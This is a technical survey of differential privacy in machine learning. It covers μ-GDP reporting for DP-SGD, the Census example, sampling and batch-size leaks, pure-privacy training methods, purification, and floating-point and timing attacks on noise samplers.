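The true curve of a Gaussian mechanism depends on one number, μ, which is the sensitivity divided by σ. The attacker's task is as hard as seeing one number and deciding whether it came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or one with mean μ, both with standard deviation 1. The lowest possible false negative rate is

f_μ(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal number is below x and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. An algorithm satisfies Gaussian differential privacy with parameter μ, or μ-GDP, if no attacker can beat this curve on any pair of neighbouring datasets. A smaller μ always means a stronger guarantee, whatever the size of the dataset.

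The table gives the highest share of members an attacker can detect (the true positive rate) at a false positive rate of 10%. The third column uses only the (ε, δ) pair, and the last uses the full Gaussian curve.

| ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | μ | Limit from the pair | Limit from μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 27% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 74% | 22% |
| 4 | 0.92 | 98% | 36% |
| 8 | 1.67 | 99.97% | 65% |

DP-SGD is more complicated than a single Gaussian release, because it has thousands of steps on random batches. Gomez and colleagues propose that developers report μ for it anyway, in three steps:

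1. Compute the exact trade-off curve with a numerical accountant.
2. Find the smallest μ whose curve never lies above the exact one. This μ is a valid guarantee even when the fit is poor.
3. Measure the misfit, which they call regret. It is the distance by which the exact curve has to move down and to the left, equally in both directions, until no part of it lies above the reported curve.

They tested this on an image classifier that other researchers had trained on CIFAR-10 with σ = 9.4 and 2,000 steps, reaching 81.4% accuracy at ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. An attacker with a false positive rate of 10% has a true positive rate of at most 61%. From the (ε, δ) pair alone, the limit would be above 99.9% (Gomez and colleagues give 99.95%), which is almost no protection. The misfit is 21.7% for the pair, 20.8% for Rényi differential privacy, 21.8% for zero-concentrated differential privacy and 0.1% for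 μ-GDP with μ = 1.57. One table in the paper prints μ = 1.3 for this run, but its noise, sampling rate and number of steps give about 1.57.

If the misfit is below 1%, the reported μ overstates the attacker's largest advantage (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) by at most two percentage points. As a rule of thumb, Gomez and colleagues expect a misfit this small for any DP-SGD run with σ of at least 2 and at least 400 steps. The rule doesn't cover VaultGemma, whose σ is 0.614, so its misfit would have to be computed.

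Gomez and colleagues also apply μ to the 2020 US Census, whose published tables contain random noise. The Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance System Production Parameters Metrics* gives ε = 19.61 for the data used to redraw voting districts, the sum of 17.14 for the file on persons and 2.47 for the file on housing units. An ε of 19.61 lets the probability of an event change by a factor of about 330 million. For the noise settings that the Bureau released in August 2022, Gomez and colleagues calculate μ = 2.702. By the Gaussian formula, this corresponds to ε = 19.6 at δ ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ but to ε = 14.6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The protection is weak either way, since an attacker with a 10% false positive rate could detect up to 92% of members in the worst case. Kifer and colleagues point out that analysts can also calculate guarantees for particular inferences about a person, and these can be stronger than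 the overall guarantee.

### Where μ-GDP does not fit

Some algorithms do not satisfy μ-GDP for any finite μ. Under μ-GDP, an attacker can never be certain whether a person's record was in the data. μ-GDP therefore excludes any method that can have infinite privacy loss, such as publishing keyboard words whose noisy counts pass a threshold. A single (ε, δ) pair with δ above zero is also not enough to derive μ, because the algorithm behind it might publish raw records.

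A pure guarantee can be converted to μ-GDP, but the result is looser. An algorithm with pure ε = 1 satisfies μ-GDP with μ = 1.23. At a false positive rate of 1%, the pure guarantee limits the true positive rate to 2.7%, while the derived μ allows up to 13.7%. For randomised response, Gomez and colleagues measured a misfit of 5.8%. For other methods, including propose-test-release and the noisy voting in PATE, nobody has yet derived a general trade-off curve. In such cases, Gomez and colleagues recommend reporting the tightest guarantee available, for example a table of the privacy profile, along with ε at a fixed δ.

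### A lower limit on the noise

Trade-off curves also lead to a general limit on DP-SGD. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, study one epoch of training on M shuffled batches. They measure leakage by κ, the greatest distance between the trade-off curve and the line for random guessing, which is 0 for perfect privacy and about 0.71 for none. They prove that at least one of these inequalities must hold:

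σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M) or κ ≥ (1/√8) · (1 − 1/√(4π ln M)).

With 10,000 batches, the threshold for σ is 0.23. Below it, κ is at least 0.32, so an attacker can keep both error rates at about 27% instead of the 50% that comes from flipping a coin. In the classical definition this forces ε to be at least about 1, and choosing a larger δ barely helps, because δ only enters the bound as

ε ≥ ln((1 + κ√2 − 2δ)/(1 − κ√2)).

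The threshold also falls very slowly as M grows, and is still 0.16 with a billion batches.

Ertan and van Dijk conclude that DP-SGD cannot combine high accuracy with strong privacy against a worst-case attacker. In their experiments, noise at the threshold lowered accuracy substantially. However, a given σ does less harm with larger batches, because σ measures the noise on the sum over a batch. VaultGemma has about 24,500 batches per epoch, which puts its threshold at 0.22. It trained with almost three times that noise by using batches of half a million sequences. The theorem therefore sets a minimum on the data and computing power needed, and few developers have as much as Google used. It covers a single epoch and extends to independently sampled batches up to constant factors. Ertan and van Dijk attribute the limit to the assumption that the attacker sees every noisy update, not to DP-SGD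 itself.

### When the code does not sample as the accountant assumes

An accountant's ε, δ and μ are valid only if the training code samples batches the way the formula requires. The usual formula assumes Poisson sampling, the independent sampling in the first step of DP-SGD. Poisson sampling is awkward in practice because batches vary in size and fetching random examples from a huge dataset is slow. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) notes that state-of-the-art implementations often shuffle the data instead and still report the Poisson guarantee.

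The error can be large. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) compares Poisson sampling with shuffling for one epoch of 10,000 steps at δ = 10⁻⁶. With σ = 0.5, ε is below 1.96 for Poisson sampling and above 10.99 for shuffling, which is almost the same as the ε for processing the data in a fixed order. With σ = 1.3, ε is below 0.031 for Poisson sampling and above 0.26 for shuffling.

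Shuffled batches leak more than Poisson-sampled ones because they all have the same size, so the other examples can reveal which batch Ana's record is in. Suppose the gradient is a single number, every example except Ana's has a clipped gradient of −1, and each batch has b examples. Each batch without Ana sums to −b. Her batch sums to −b + 2 if her gradient is +1, and to −b + 1 if a blank replaces her record. The attacker checks whether any of the 10,000 noisy sums exceeds −b + 2.4. With σ = 0.5, this happens in 21.8% of runs with her record and 1.0% of runs without it. At ε = 1.96, δ must be at least 0.218 − e^1.96 · 0.0104, or about 0.14. A developer who used the Poisson formula would have reported δ = 10⁻⁶ for the same ε.

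With Poisson sampling, the other examples carry no information about where Ana's record is, because each one enters a batch independently of hers.

In *Scalable DP-SGD*, Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024) extended the analysis to several epochs and compared models trained with shuffling and with Poisson sampling. The two methods gave similar accuracy at the same σ. When each had its own privacy accounting, shuffling did worse at small ε, even with an optimistic estimate of its privacy. They also made Poisson sampling practical for large datasets. Their code sets a maximum batch size, drops random examples from larger batches and pads smaller ones with examples of zero weight. The privacy analysis includes a small correction for the dropped examples. VaultGemma uses this method, and padding makes up less than 2% of each batch.

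Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, found a related problem in the last step of DP-SGD, where the code divides the noisy sum by a batch size. Under add-or-remove adjacency, the batch size, and therefore the scale of the noise, can depend on whether Ana's record is present. The difference is tiny in any one coordinate, but an attacker can estimate the scale from all coordinates together, so the leak grows with model size. In one of their examples, an attacker who misses half of the members has a false positive rate below 20%, although it should be above 40% under the claimed guarantee.

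In audits of the code for four published methods, three of which use the Opacus library, every method leaked more than the standard analysis allows. The datasets were small because such audits are too slow on large ones. The problem disappears if the developer divides by a constant chosen without the private data, since that is post-processing. Dividing by the expected batch size is also harmless under zero-out adjacency, where both datasets have the same number of records.

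### What developers should disclose

In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), written partly to meet an assignment in the 2023 US executive order on AI. Near and colleagues use a "differential privacy pyramid" to arrange the factors that a buyer or developer should check, and they list "privacy hazards", common pitfalls in turning the mathematics into working software.

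The 12 specialists whom Dibia and colleagues interviewed agreed that ε, δ and the unit of privacy belong on any label for a private release. Seven of them said that people often overlook the unit. They also wanted the label to give the mechanism, settings such as the clipping norm and the noise multiplier, who holds the raw data, and the results of actual attacks. The sample is small, and the researchers recruited most of it through their own contacts and a specialist mailing list.

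Of the three specialists who discussed showing δ to the general public, one thought it somewhat important and two did not. One of the two reasoned that nobody needs to see δ if everyone agrees on a very small value. But the values suggested in the same interviews ranged from 1/√n to well below 1/n, a factor of more than 10,000 for a million records.

The interviewees rarely mentioned implementation details, even though the sampling method alone can change δ from 10⁻⁶ to more than 0.1. If a developer also publishes the sampling method, the sampling rate, the noise multiplier, the number of steps and the definition of neighbouring datasets, others can recompute the guarantee at any δ they choose.

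## Ways to train with pure privacy and what they cost

DP-SGD cannot reach δ = 0, but other training methods can. Most of them suit small models with convex losses, and the one that works for any network protects only the labels. A newer technique, purification, modifies the output of an approximate method so that it satisfies pure privacy, but the loss in accuracy again grows with the number of parameters.

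### One pass over the data

Under pure privacy, the ε values of many steps add up only if the steps share records. *Stochastic gradient descent with differentially private updates* (Song, Chaudhuri and Sarwate, 2013) avoids sharing by dividing the data into batches that do not overlap and using each batch once. Each step adds spherical noise to a sum of gradients, each of length at most C.

Ana's record is in only one batch, so if only her record changes, every other step still computes the same function of the earlier parameters. The probability of a sequence of noisy gradients is a product with one term per step, and only the term for Ana's batch changes, by a factor of at most e^ε. A pass of 10,000 steps therefore has the same pure ε as a single step.

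The noise at each step has an average length of dC/ε, while the sum of b gradients has a length of at most bC. The noise is longer than the sum unless the batch holds more than d/ε examples. At ε = 1, this threshold is 50 examples for a logistic regression with 50 features and a million for a network with a million parameters. Song, Chaudhuri and Sarwate found that private training varied widely from run to run, and that moderately larger batches improved it a lot. But larger batches leave fewer steps in a pass over the data, and a second pass doubles ε.

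Many passes over the data do not help much either. For convex losses, Lin and colleagues give an excess risk of about √(d/(nε)) for gradient descent with noise that gives pure privacy at every step, while the best pure rate is d/(nε). With T steps on the full dataset, the optimisation error falls as 1/√T, but each step has a privacy budget of only ε/T, so its noise grows in proportion to T. The best T is about nε/d. With 100 parameters, 100,000 records and ε = 1, that is 1,000 steps and an excess risk of about 0.03, or 30 times the best pure rate. If d exceeds nε, the formula gives a best T of less than one step.

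### Adding noise to the finished model

A developer can also train without noise, then add noise once to the finished model. This requires a bound on how far one record can move the model's parameters. Nobody has a useful bound for neural networks, but Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate (2011), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, prove one for convex losses with a regulariser, a penalty on large parameters. They minimise the average loss plus (Λ/2)·‖θ‖², where θ is the vector of parameters and Λ sets the strength of the penalty. They assume that each record's feature vector has length at most 1 and that the slope of the loss is at most 1.

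1. The penalty makes the objective curve upwards in every direction, so its gradient changes by at least Λ per unit of distance.
2. Replacing one record changes the gradient by at most 2/n at any θ.
3. At the old minimum the old gradient is zero, so the new gradient there has length at most 2/n. The new minimum is therefore at most 2/(nΛ) away.

Adding spherical noise scaled to this distance gives pure privacy, and the noise has an average length of 2d/(nΛε). With n = 100,000, Λ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the minimum moves by at most 0.002, and the average noise length is 0.2 for 100 parameters and 2,000 for a million. The parameter vector of a logistic regression trained with this penalty is never longer than about 12, so the million-parameter model would be almost entirely noise. A larger Λ reduces the noise but also pulls the parameters towards zero.

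Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate also introduced objective perturbation, which adds a random linear term to the objective before minimising it. The size of this term does not depend on Λ, and in their experiments the method generally outperformed adding noise to the output. It needs a loss with a second derivative, which excludes the standard support vector machine unless the developer smooths its loss. The proof pairs each released model with exactly one noise vector, and this pairing holds only at the exact minimum, so the guarantee does not cover an optimiser that stops a little early.

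*Bolt-on Differential Privacy for Scalable Stochastic Gradient Descent-based Analytics* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2016) removes the need for an exact minimum. The method runs ordinary stochastic gradient descent for k passes and adds noise to the final parameters. If the loss is smooth and convex and the step size η is small enough, a gradient step on the same record never moves two models farther apart. Two runs whose data differ in one record therefore separate only at the k steps that use it, by at most 2Lη each, where L is the largest possible gradient length, so the sensitivity is 2kLη. With a regulariser and shrinking steps, later steps pull the two runs together, and the sensitivity no longer depends on k.

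Wu and colleagues report up to four times the test accuracy of two earlier private methods that add noise during training, including the one from 2013. On MNIST they first projected the images onto fewer dimensions with a random matrix, because the noise grows slightly faster than the number of dimensions, d. The argument fails for neural networks because, when the loss is not convex, a gradient step can push two models apart and later steps can widen the gap.

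### Losses with no limit on the gradient

These methods all need a known limit on the gradient's length. Linear regression with squared loss has no such limit if the features are unbounded. DP-SGD imposes one by clipping, but Lowy (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Pure ε-Differentially Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Heavy Tails*, had to abandon clipped gradients under pure privacy. Methods that add noise to clipped gradients are optimal under zero-concentrated privacy, but they take many steps and rely on privacy loss adding up more slowly than it does under pure privacy.

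Lowy limits the loss function instead of its gradients. The Lipschitz extension of a loss f replaces it with

f_C(θ) = min over θ′ of [f(θ′) + C · ‖θ − θ′‖],

which is still convex, never exceeds f and never has a slope above C. For example, with C = 2 the loss θ² stays the same between −1 and 1 and continues outside as the straight line 2|θ| − 1. Since the slope now has a limit, one dose of noise on the regularised minimum is enough. The algorithm repeats three steps:

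1. Minimise the extended loss, plus a regulariser, over the current region.
2. Add spherical noise to the result.
3. Draw a ball around the noisy point that very probably contains the true minimum, and use this ball as the next region.

The repetition is necessary because the extension distorts the loss in proportion to the size of the region. The region shrinks so quickly that very few rounds are enough.

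The excess risk on new data is about G_k·D·(d/(nε))^(1−1/k) + G₂·D/√n. Here D is the diameter of the parameter set, and G_k measures the typical gradient length through its k-th moment, which Lowy assumes is finite. A lower bound matches this rate up to logarithmic factors. With 1,000 parameters, a million records, ε = 1 and G_k = D = 1, the first term is 0.032 if only the second moment is finite and 0.0056 if the fourth is. As k grows, the term approaches 0.001, its value for gradients of bounded length.

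Pure privacy also constrains the optimiser, because one that occasionally failed to get close to the minimum would bring δ back. Lowy's solver therefore stops only when the gradients computed so far guarantee that it is close enough. The privacy guarantee then holds in every run, and chance can affect only accuracy and running time. The running time is polynomial with high probability, and always polynomial if the steepest possible slope is not too large. Lowy leaves open whether the algorithm is practical for training models.

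### Sampling a model

The exponential mechanism draws θ at random, without adding noise, with probability density proportional to exp(−ε · F(θ)/(2s)), where F is the total loss on the training data and s is the most that one record can change F. Changing a record changes the exponent by at most ε/2, so it changes the exponential by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). The normalizing constant also changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). The density therefore changes by a factor of at most e^ε, so the mechanism satisfies pure ε-DP.

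The number of parameters, d, matters here because good models occupy a tiny share of the parameter space. Models within a tenth of the region's radius of its centre fill only 10^(−d) of its volume. To offset this, the exponent must be about 230 higher there with 100 parameters, and about 2.3 million higher with a million. The exponent grows in proportion to the number of records, so the number of records needed grows in proportion to d.

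Nobody can compute the density at every θ, so programs use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through the parameter space whose long-run distribution is the target. A program has to stop the walk after finitely many steps. Suppose the walk's distribution is then within total variation distance β of the target on every dataset. Bertazzi, Johnston and colleagues (2025) show in *Differential privacy guarantees of Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithms* that if the target satisfies (ε, δ)-DP, the walk's output satisfies (ε, δ + β(e^ε + 1))-DP. For a purely private target with ε = 1 and β = 10⁻⁶, the output's δ is about 3.7 × 10⁻⁶. A longer walk reduces this δ but does not bring it to zero.

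To keep the guarantee pure, a sampler must get every probability right to within a bounded factor, because that kind of error adds to ε rather than δ. Bassily and colleagues proved that a random walk on a fine grid does this. Its running time grows as the larger of d⁴n³ and d³n⁴ε. *Differentially Private Bilevel Optimization* (Lowy and Liu, 2025) extends the grid walk to problems where one optimisation is nested inside another, such as tuning a regulariser. The algorithm can compute the loss only approximately, but a bounded error in the loss changes each probability by a bounded factor, so the guarantee stays pure. Up to logarithmic factors, the algorithm's excess risk depends on d, n and ε in the same way as for ordinary convex losses, and d counts only the outer problem's parameters.

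The accuracy results and running times rely on convexity. In a neural network's loss landscape, a random walk can stay near one solution for an extremely long time, and nobody can prove how close it is to the target. The formula from Bertazzi and colleagues therefore gives no useful δ.

### When only the labels are secret

In some applications the inputs are not private. For example, an advertising company already knows which advertisement it showed to each person, and only needs to protect whether that person bought the product. Neighbouring datasets then differ in only one label, and a version of the two-coin survey gives pure privacy for a network of any size.

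With K possible labels, the developer keeps each true label with probability e^ε/(e^ε + K − 1) and otherwise replaces it with one of the other labels at random. Any recorded label is then at most e^ε times as likely under one true label as under another. Post-processing preserves this guarantee, so the developer can train on the recorded labels for any number of epochs without clipping gradients or adding noise to them. The table gives the probability that a recorded label is the true one.

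| Possible labels | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 88% | 98% |
| 10 | 23% | 45% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.7% | 5% |

A network can learn from randomised labels even when most of them are wrong. With ten classes and ε = 1, the true label appears 23% of the time and each of the others 8.5%. Among 120 similar images of the same class, the true label appears about 18 more times than any particular wrong label, a gap of three standard deviations. The loss of accuracy depends on the number of possible labels, not the number of parameters. Each label is randomised separately, as in the local model, where allowing a nonzero δ does not improve accuracy.

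Randomising labels needs another step when there are a thousand classes. The developer can train a first model on the randomised labels of half the data, use it to list the ten most likely labels for each remaining example, and randomise that example's label within its list. Each label is still randomised only once, so ε does not grow. At ε = 1, a true label that is on the list stays unchanged 23% of the time, compared with 0.3% when randomising over all thousand classes.

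The guarantee does not cover the inputs, so a model trained this way may memorise a patient's scan or reveal that the patient was in the dataset, even though the diagnosis is protected.

### Purification

Purification starts from the output of an approximate method, such as the final parameters of DP-SGD. The parameters must lie in a known convex set, for example a ball. Lin and colleagues then take two steps:

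1. With a small probability ω, replace the parameters with a point drawn uniformly from the set.
2. Add independent Laplace noise of scale 2Δ/ε′ to every coordinate.

For a ball of diameter R in d dimensions, Δ = 4R · √d · (δ/(2ω))^(1/d). If the original method satisfies (ε, δ)-DP, the result satisfies pure (ε + ε′)-DP.

The proof uses the total variation form of approximate privacy, in which the outputs on D and D′ are each within about δ of two distributions P and Q that satisfy the pure bound. A tiny amount of probability may therefore be misplaced, possibly by a long distance. Mixing in the uniform distribution puts some probability everywhere. If every ball of radius Δ holds more of this uniform probability than the misplaced amount, shifts of at most about Δ can correct the whole discrepancy. Laplace noise hides a shift of this size the same way it hides one record's effect on a count.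 The privacy loss between D and D′ is then at most the sum of ε′/2 from D to P, ε from P to Q, and ε′/2 from Q to D′.

The exponent 1/d comes from the volume of a small ball, which shrinks as Δ^d. In one dimension, a modest δ keeps Δ small. But with 100 parameters, ω = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, Δ is about 33 times the diameter of the set, and the Laplace noise makes the model useless. To keep Δ small, δ has to be of order Δ^d.

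Lin and colleagues show that this relation is tight up to a constant. They take a uniform distribution on a unit ball and move all the probability within a small distance Δ of the centre to the centre. The total variation distance between the two distributions is only Δ^d, yet some probability has moved by Δ. In a million dimensions with Δ = 0.5, the total variation distance is about 10^(−301,000).

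For DP-SGD, they recommend ω = 1/n² and

δ = 2ω/(16·R·d·n²)^d.

With these settings and ε′ = ε, purification moves the parameters by at most 1/(n²ε) + R/n² on average, which is negligible. The accuracy loss comes earlier, from the noise DP-SGD needs to meet this δ. For a million parameters, 100,000 records and R = 1, the bracket is 1.6 × 10¹⁷. Because it is raised to the power of a million, δ has about 17 million zeros after the decimal point. The usual formula for a single Gaussian release with sensitivity 1 requires σ of about 8,900/ε at this δ, compared with 4.84/ε at δ = 10⁻⁵.

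Since ln(1/δ) is now roughly proportional to d, the rate √(d·log(1/δ))/(nε) becomes d/(nε) up to logarithmic factors. The stronger dependence on dimension has therefore returned, as the packing lower bounds require. For one release, purification needs even more noise than the spherical mechanism, which adds only 1,000/ε per coordinate. Purification helps when there are many steps, because the required Gaussian noise grows only with the square root of the number of steps. The table gives the noise per coordinate for a million parameters with sensitivity 1 at every step, ε = 1 for the whole run and no random sampling.

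| Steps | Spherical, pure at each step | Gaussian, δ small enough to purify | Gaussian, δ = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 8,900 | 4.84 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 89,000 | 48.4 |
| 10,000 | 10 million | 890,000 | 484 |

The third column does not include the ε′ that purification adds. With ε′ = ε the pure total is 2, but the developer could reduce ε′ to 0.01 by making δ smaller, which raises the Gaussian noise by about 6%.

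The main gain is in computing time. The next table compares three pure methods for a convex loss, with 100 parameters, 100,000 records and ε = 1. It uses the rates from Lin and colleagues, without constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Excess risk | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace noise at every step | 0.03 | 10¹⁰ |
| Exponential mechanism on a grid | 0.001 | 10²⁶ |
| Purified DP-SGD | 0.001 | 10¹⁰ |

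Purified DP-SGD achieves the optimal rate for pure differential privacy, up to logarithmic factors, with about as much computation as ordinary noisy training. Lowy found that the same approach works for losses with unbounded gradients, but that it loses extra logarithmic factors and is more cumbersome than a direct method.

### Where pure privacy costs little

Lin and colleagues argue that the "worse utility" of pure privacy is "oftentimes a myth". Besides the histogram, they give the example of a large set of k averages over records of d bits each. Laplace noise gives an error of order k/(nε), much larger than the √(k·log(1/δ))/(nε) of Gaussian noise. But the K-norm mechanism, a pure method from Hardt and Talwar that shapes its noise to the queries, achieves √(kd)/(nε). With k = 10,000 and d = 20, and leaving out the common factor 1/(nε), the errors are 10,000 for Laplace noise, 339 for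 Gaussian noise at δ = 10⁻⁵ and 447 for the K-norm mechanism.

Sparse models are a third case. If the absolute values of the parameters must add up to at most 1, the Frank–Wolfe method builds the model from a few coordinates at a time, so the result has few nonzero entries. The developer can then compress it to a much lower dimension, purify it there and recover the full vector. The excess risk is of order √(log d/(nε)). With a million parameters, 100,000 records and ε = 1, that is about 0.012, compared with 0.006 for the approximate version at δ = 10⁻⁵, ignoring constants. The method also requires a smooth convex loss.

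Purification also extends propose-test-release and the stability test to pure privacy, but with poor constants. To purify a choice from a finite list, the algorithm writes its position in the list as a string of bits, purifies the bits as if they were coordinates, and rounds the results back to bits. For a list of a million diagnoses, this takes 20 bits and a δ below about 10⁻⁹⁶ at ε = 1. The threshold of the stability test rises from 11.5 to about 221, so a hospital where influenza leads asthma by 40 patients would no longer get an answer. Adding Laplace noise to all million counts would require a lead of only a few dozen.

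These examples support the claim for tasks where the answer has few effective dimensions or each person affects few numbers. They do not cover neural networks, and Lin and colleagues list deep learning models as future work.

### Choosing the settings

The choice of learning rate and regulariser also needs a pure guarantee if it depends on private data. Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate train one model per setting on separate parts of the data and use the exponential mechanism to choose among them. The whole procedure is pure, but with ten settings each model trains on at most a tenth of the records.

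*Near-Optimal Generalized Private Testing* (Chaturvedi, Henzinger and Upadhyay, 2026) gives an alternative that does not split the data. Its algorithm goes through a sequence of private yes-or-no procedures, such as "train with this setting and check whether the accuracy passes 90%", and stops at the first one that returns "yes" often enough. It runs each procedure a random number of times and releases only the decision to stop or continue. These decisions satisfy pure privacy even if the procedures are only approximately private. Each procedure's δ slightly shifts the cut-offs for how often it must return "yes", which causes a small loss of accuracy, much as in purification.

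The test is imprecise unless each procedure is very private. Suppose the algorithm should accept procedures that return "yes" at least 90% of the time, with a 5% chance of any error. If each procedure has 1% of the algorithm's total ε, the theorem guarantees that the tenth is rejected if it returns "yes" less than about 82% of the time. If each has 10%, the guarantee applies only below about 1%. The test does not release the final model, so the model also needs its own privacy guarantee.

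### Pure guarantees on real computers

The proofs assume that a program can draw noise from a continuous distribution. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision and lie closer together near zero. In 2011, Ilya Mironov showed that common code for Laplace noise can therefore never produce certain values. If an attacker knows that the true count is 99 or 100, she can subtract each from the published number and check which remainder the noise code could have produced. If only one is possible, she knows the count. The privacy loss is then infinite, although the proof says it is at most ε.

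Jin, McMurtry and colleagues (*Are We There Yet?*, 2021) carried out the same kind of attack on Gaussian noise. It worked against the samplers in NumPy, PyTorch and the Go language, and against DP-SGD in the Opacus library, where it succeeded in up to 92.56% of attempts. An attack can succeed this often only if δ is far above 10⁻⁵, so floating-point errors can break approximate guarantees as well as pure ones. Opacus has since proposed a fix.

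Samplers that return whole numbers avoid the problem, but Jin and colleagues found another leak in them. These samplers keep flipping a simulated coin until it lands heads, and larger noise takes more flips. An attacker who timed the program recovered the secret from a sum with discrete Laplace noise in up to 99.65% of attempts.

Purification is particularly vulnerable to rounding. In the million-parameter example at ε = 1, the final Laplace noise has a scale of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. Typical parameters in a ball of diameter 1 are at most about 0.0005 in magnitude, and near that value, neighbouring single-precision numbers are about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ apart. Rounding would therefore almost always remove the noise, leaving the approximate output unchanged. Double precision is fine enough to preserve the noise, but δ would be smaller than the smallest positive double-precision number, about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴, so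 the accounting code would have to work with the logarithm of δ.

Pure privacy is also limited by how programs generate random numbers, which is from a seed, often of 128 or 256 bits. With a 256-bit seed, training on a given dataset can produce at most 2²⁵⁶ different models, a minute fraction of all the settings of a million parameters. The models possible on D and on D′ will hardly ever coincide, so someone who could try every seed could tell the datasets apart. No real attacker can do that if the generator is cryptographic. The guarantee then protects against attackers with limited computing power, and a tiny δ can account for their remaining chance of success, which the pure definition does not allow.
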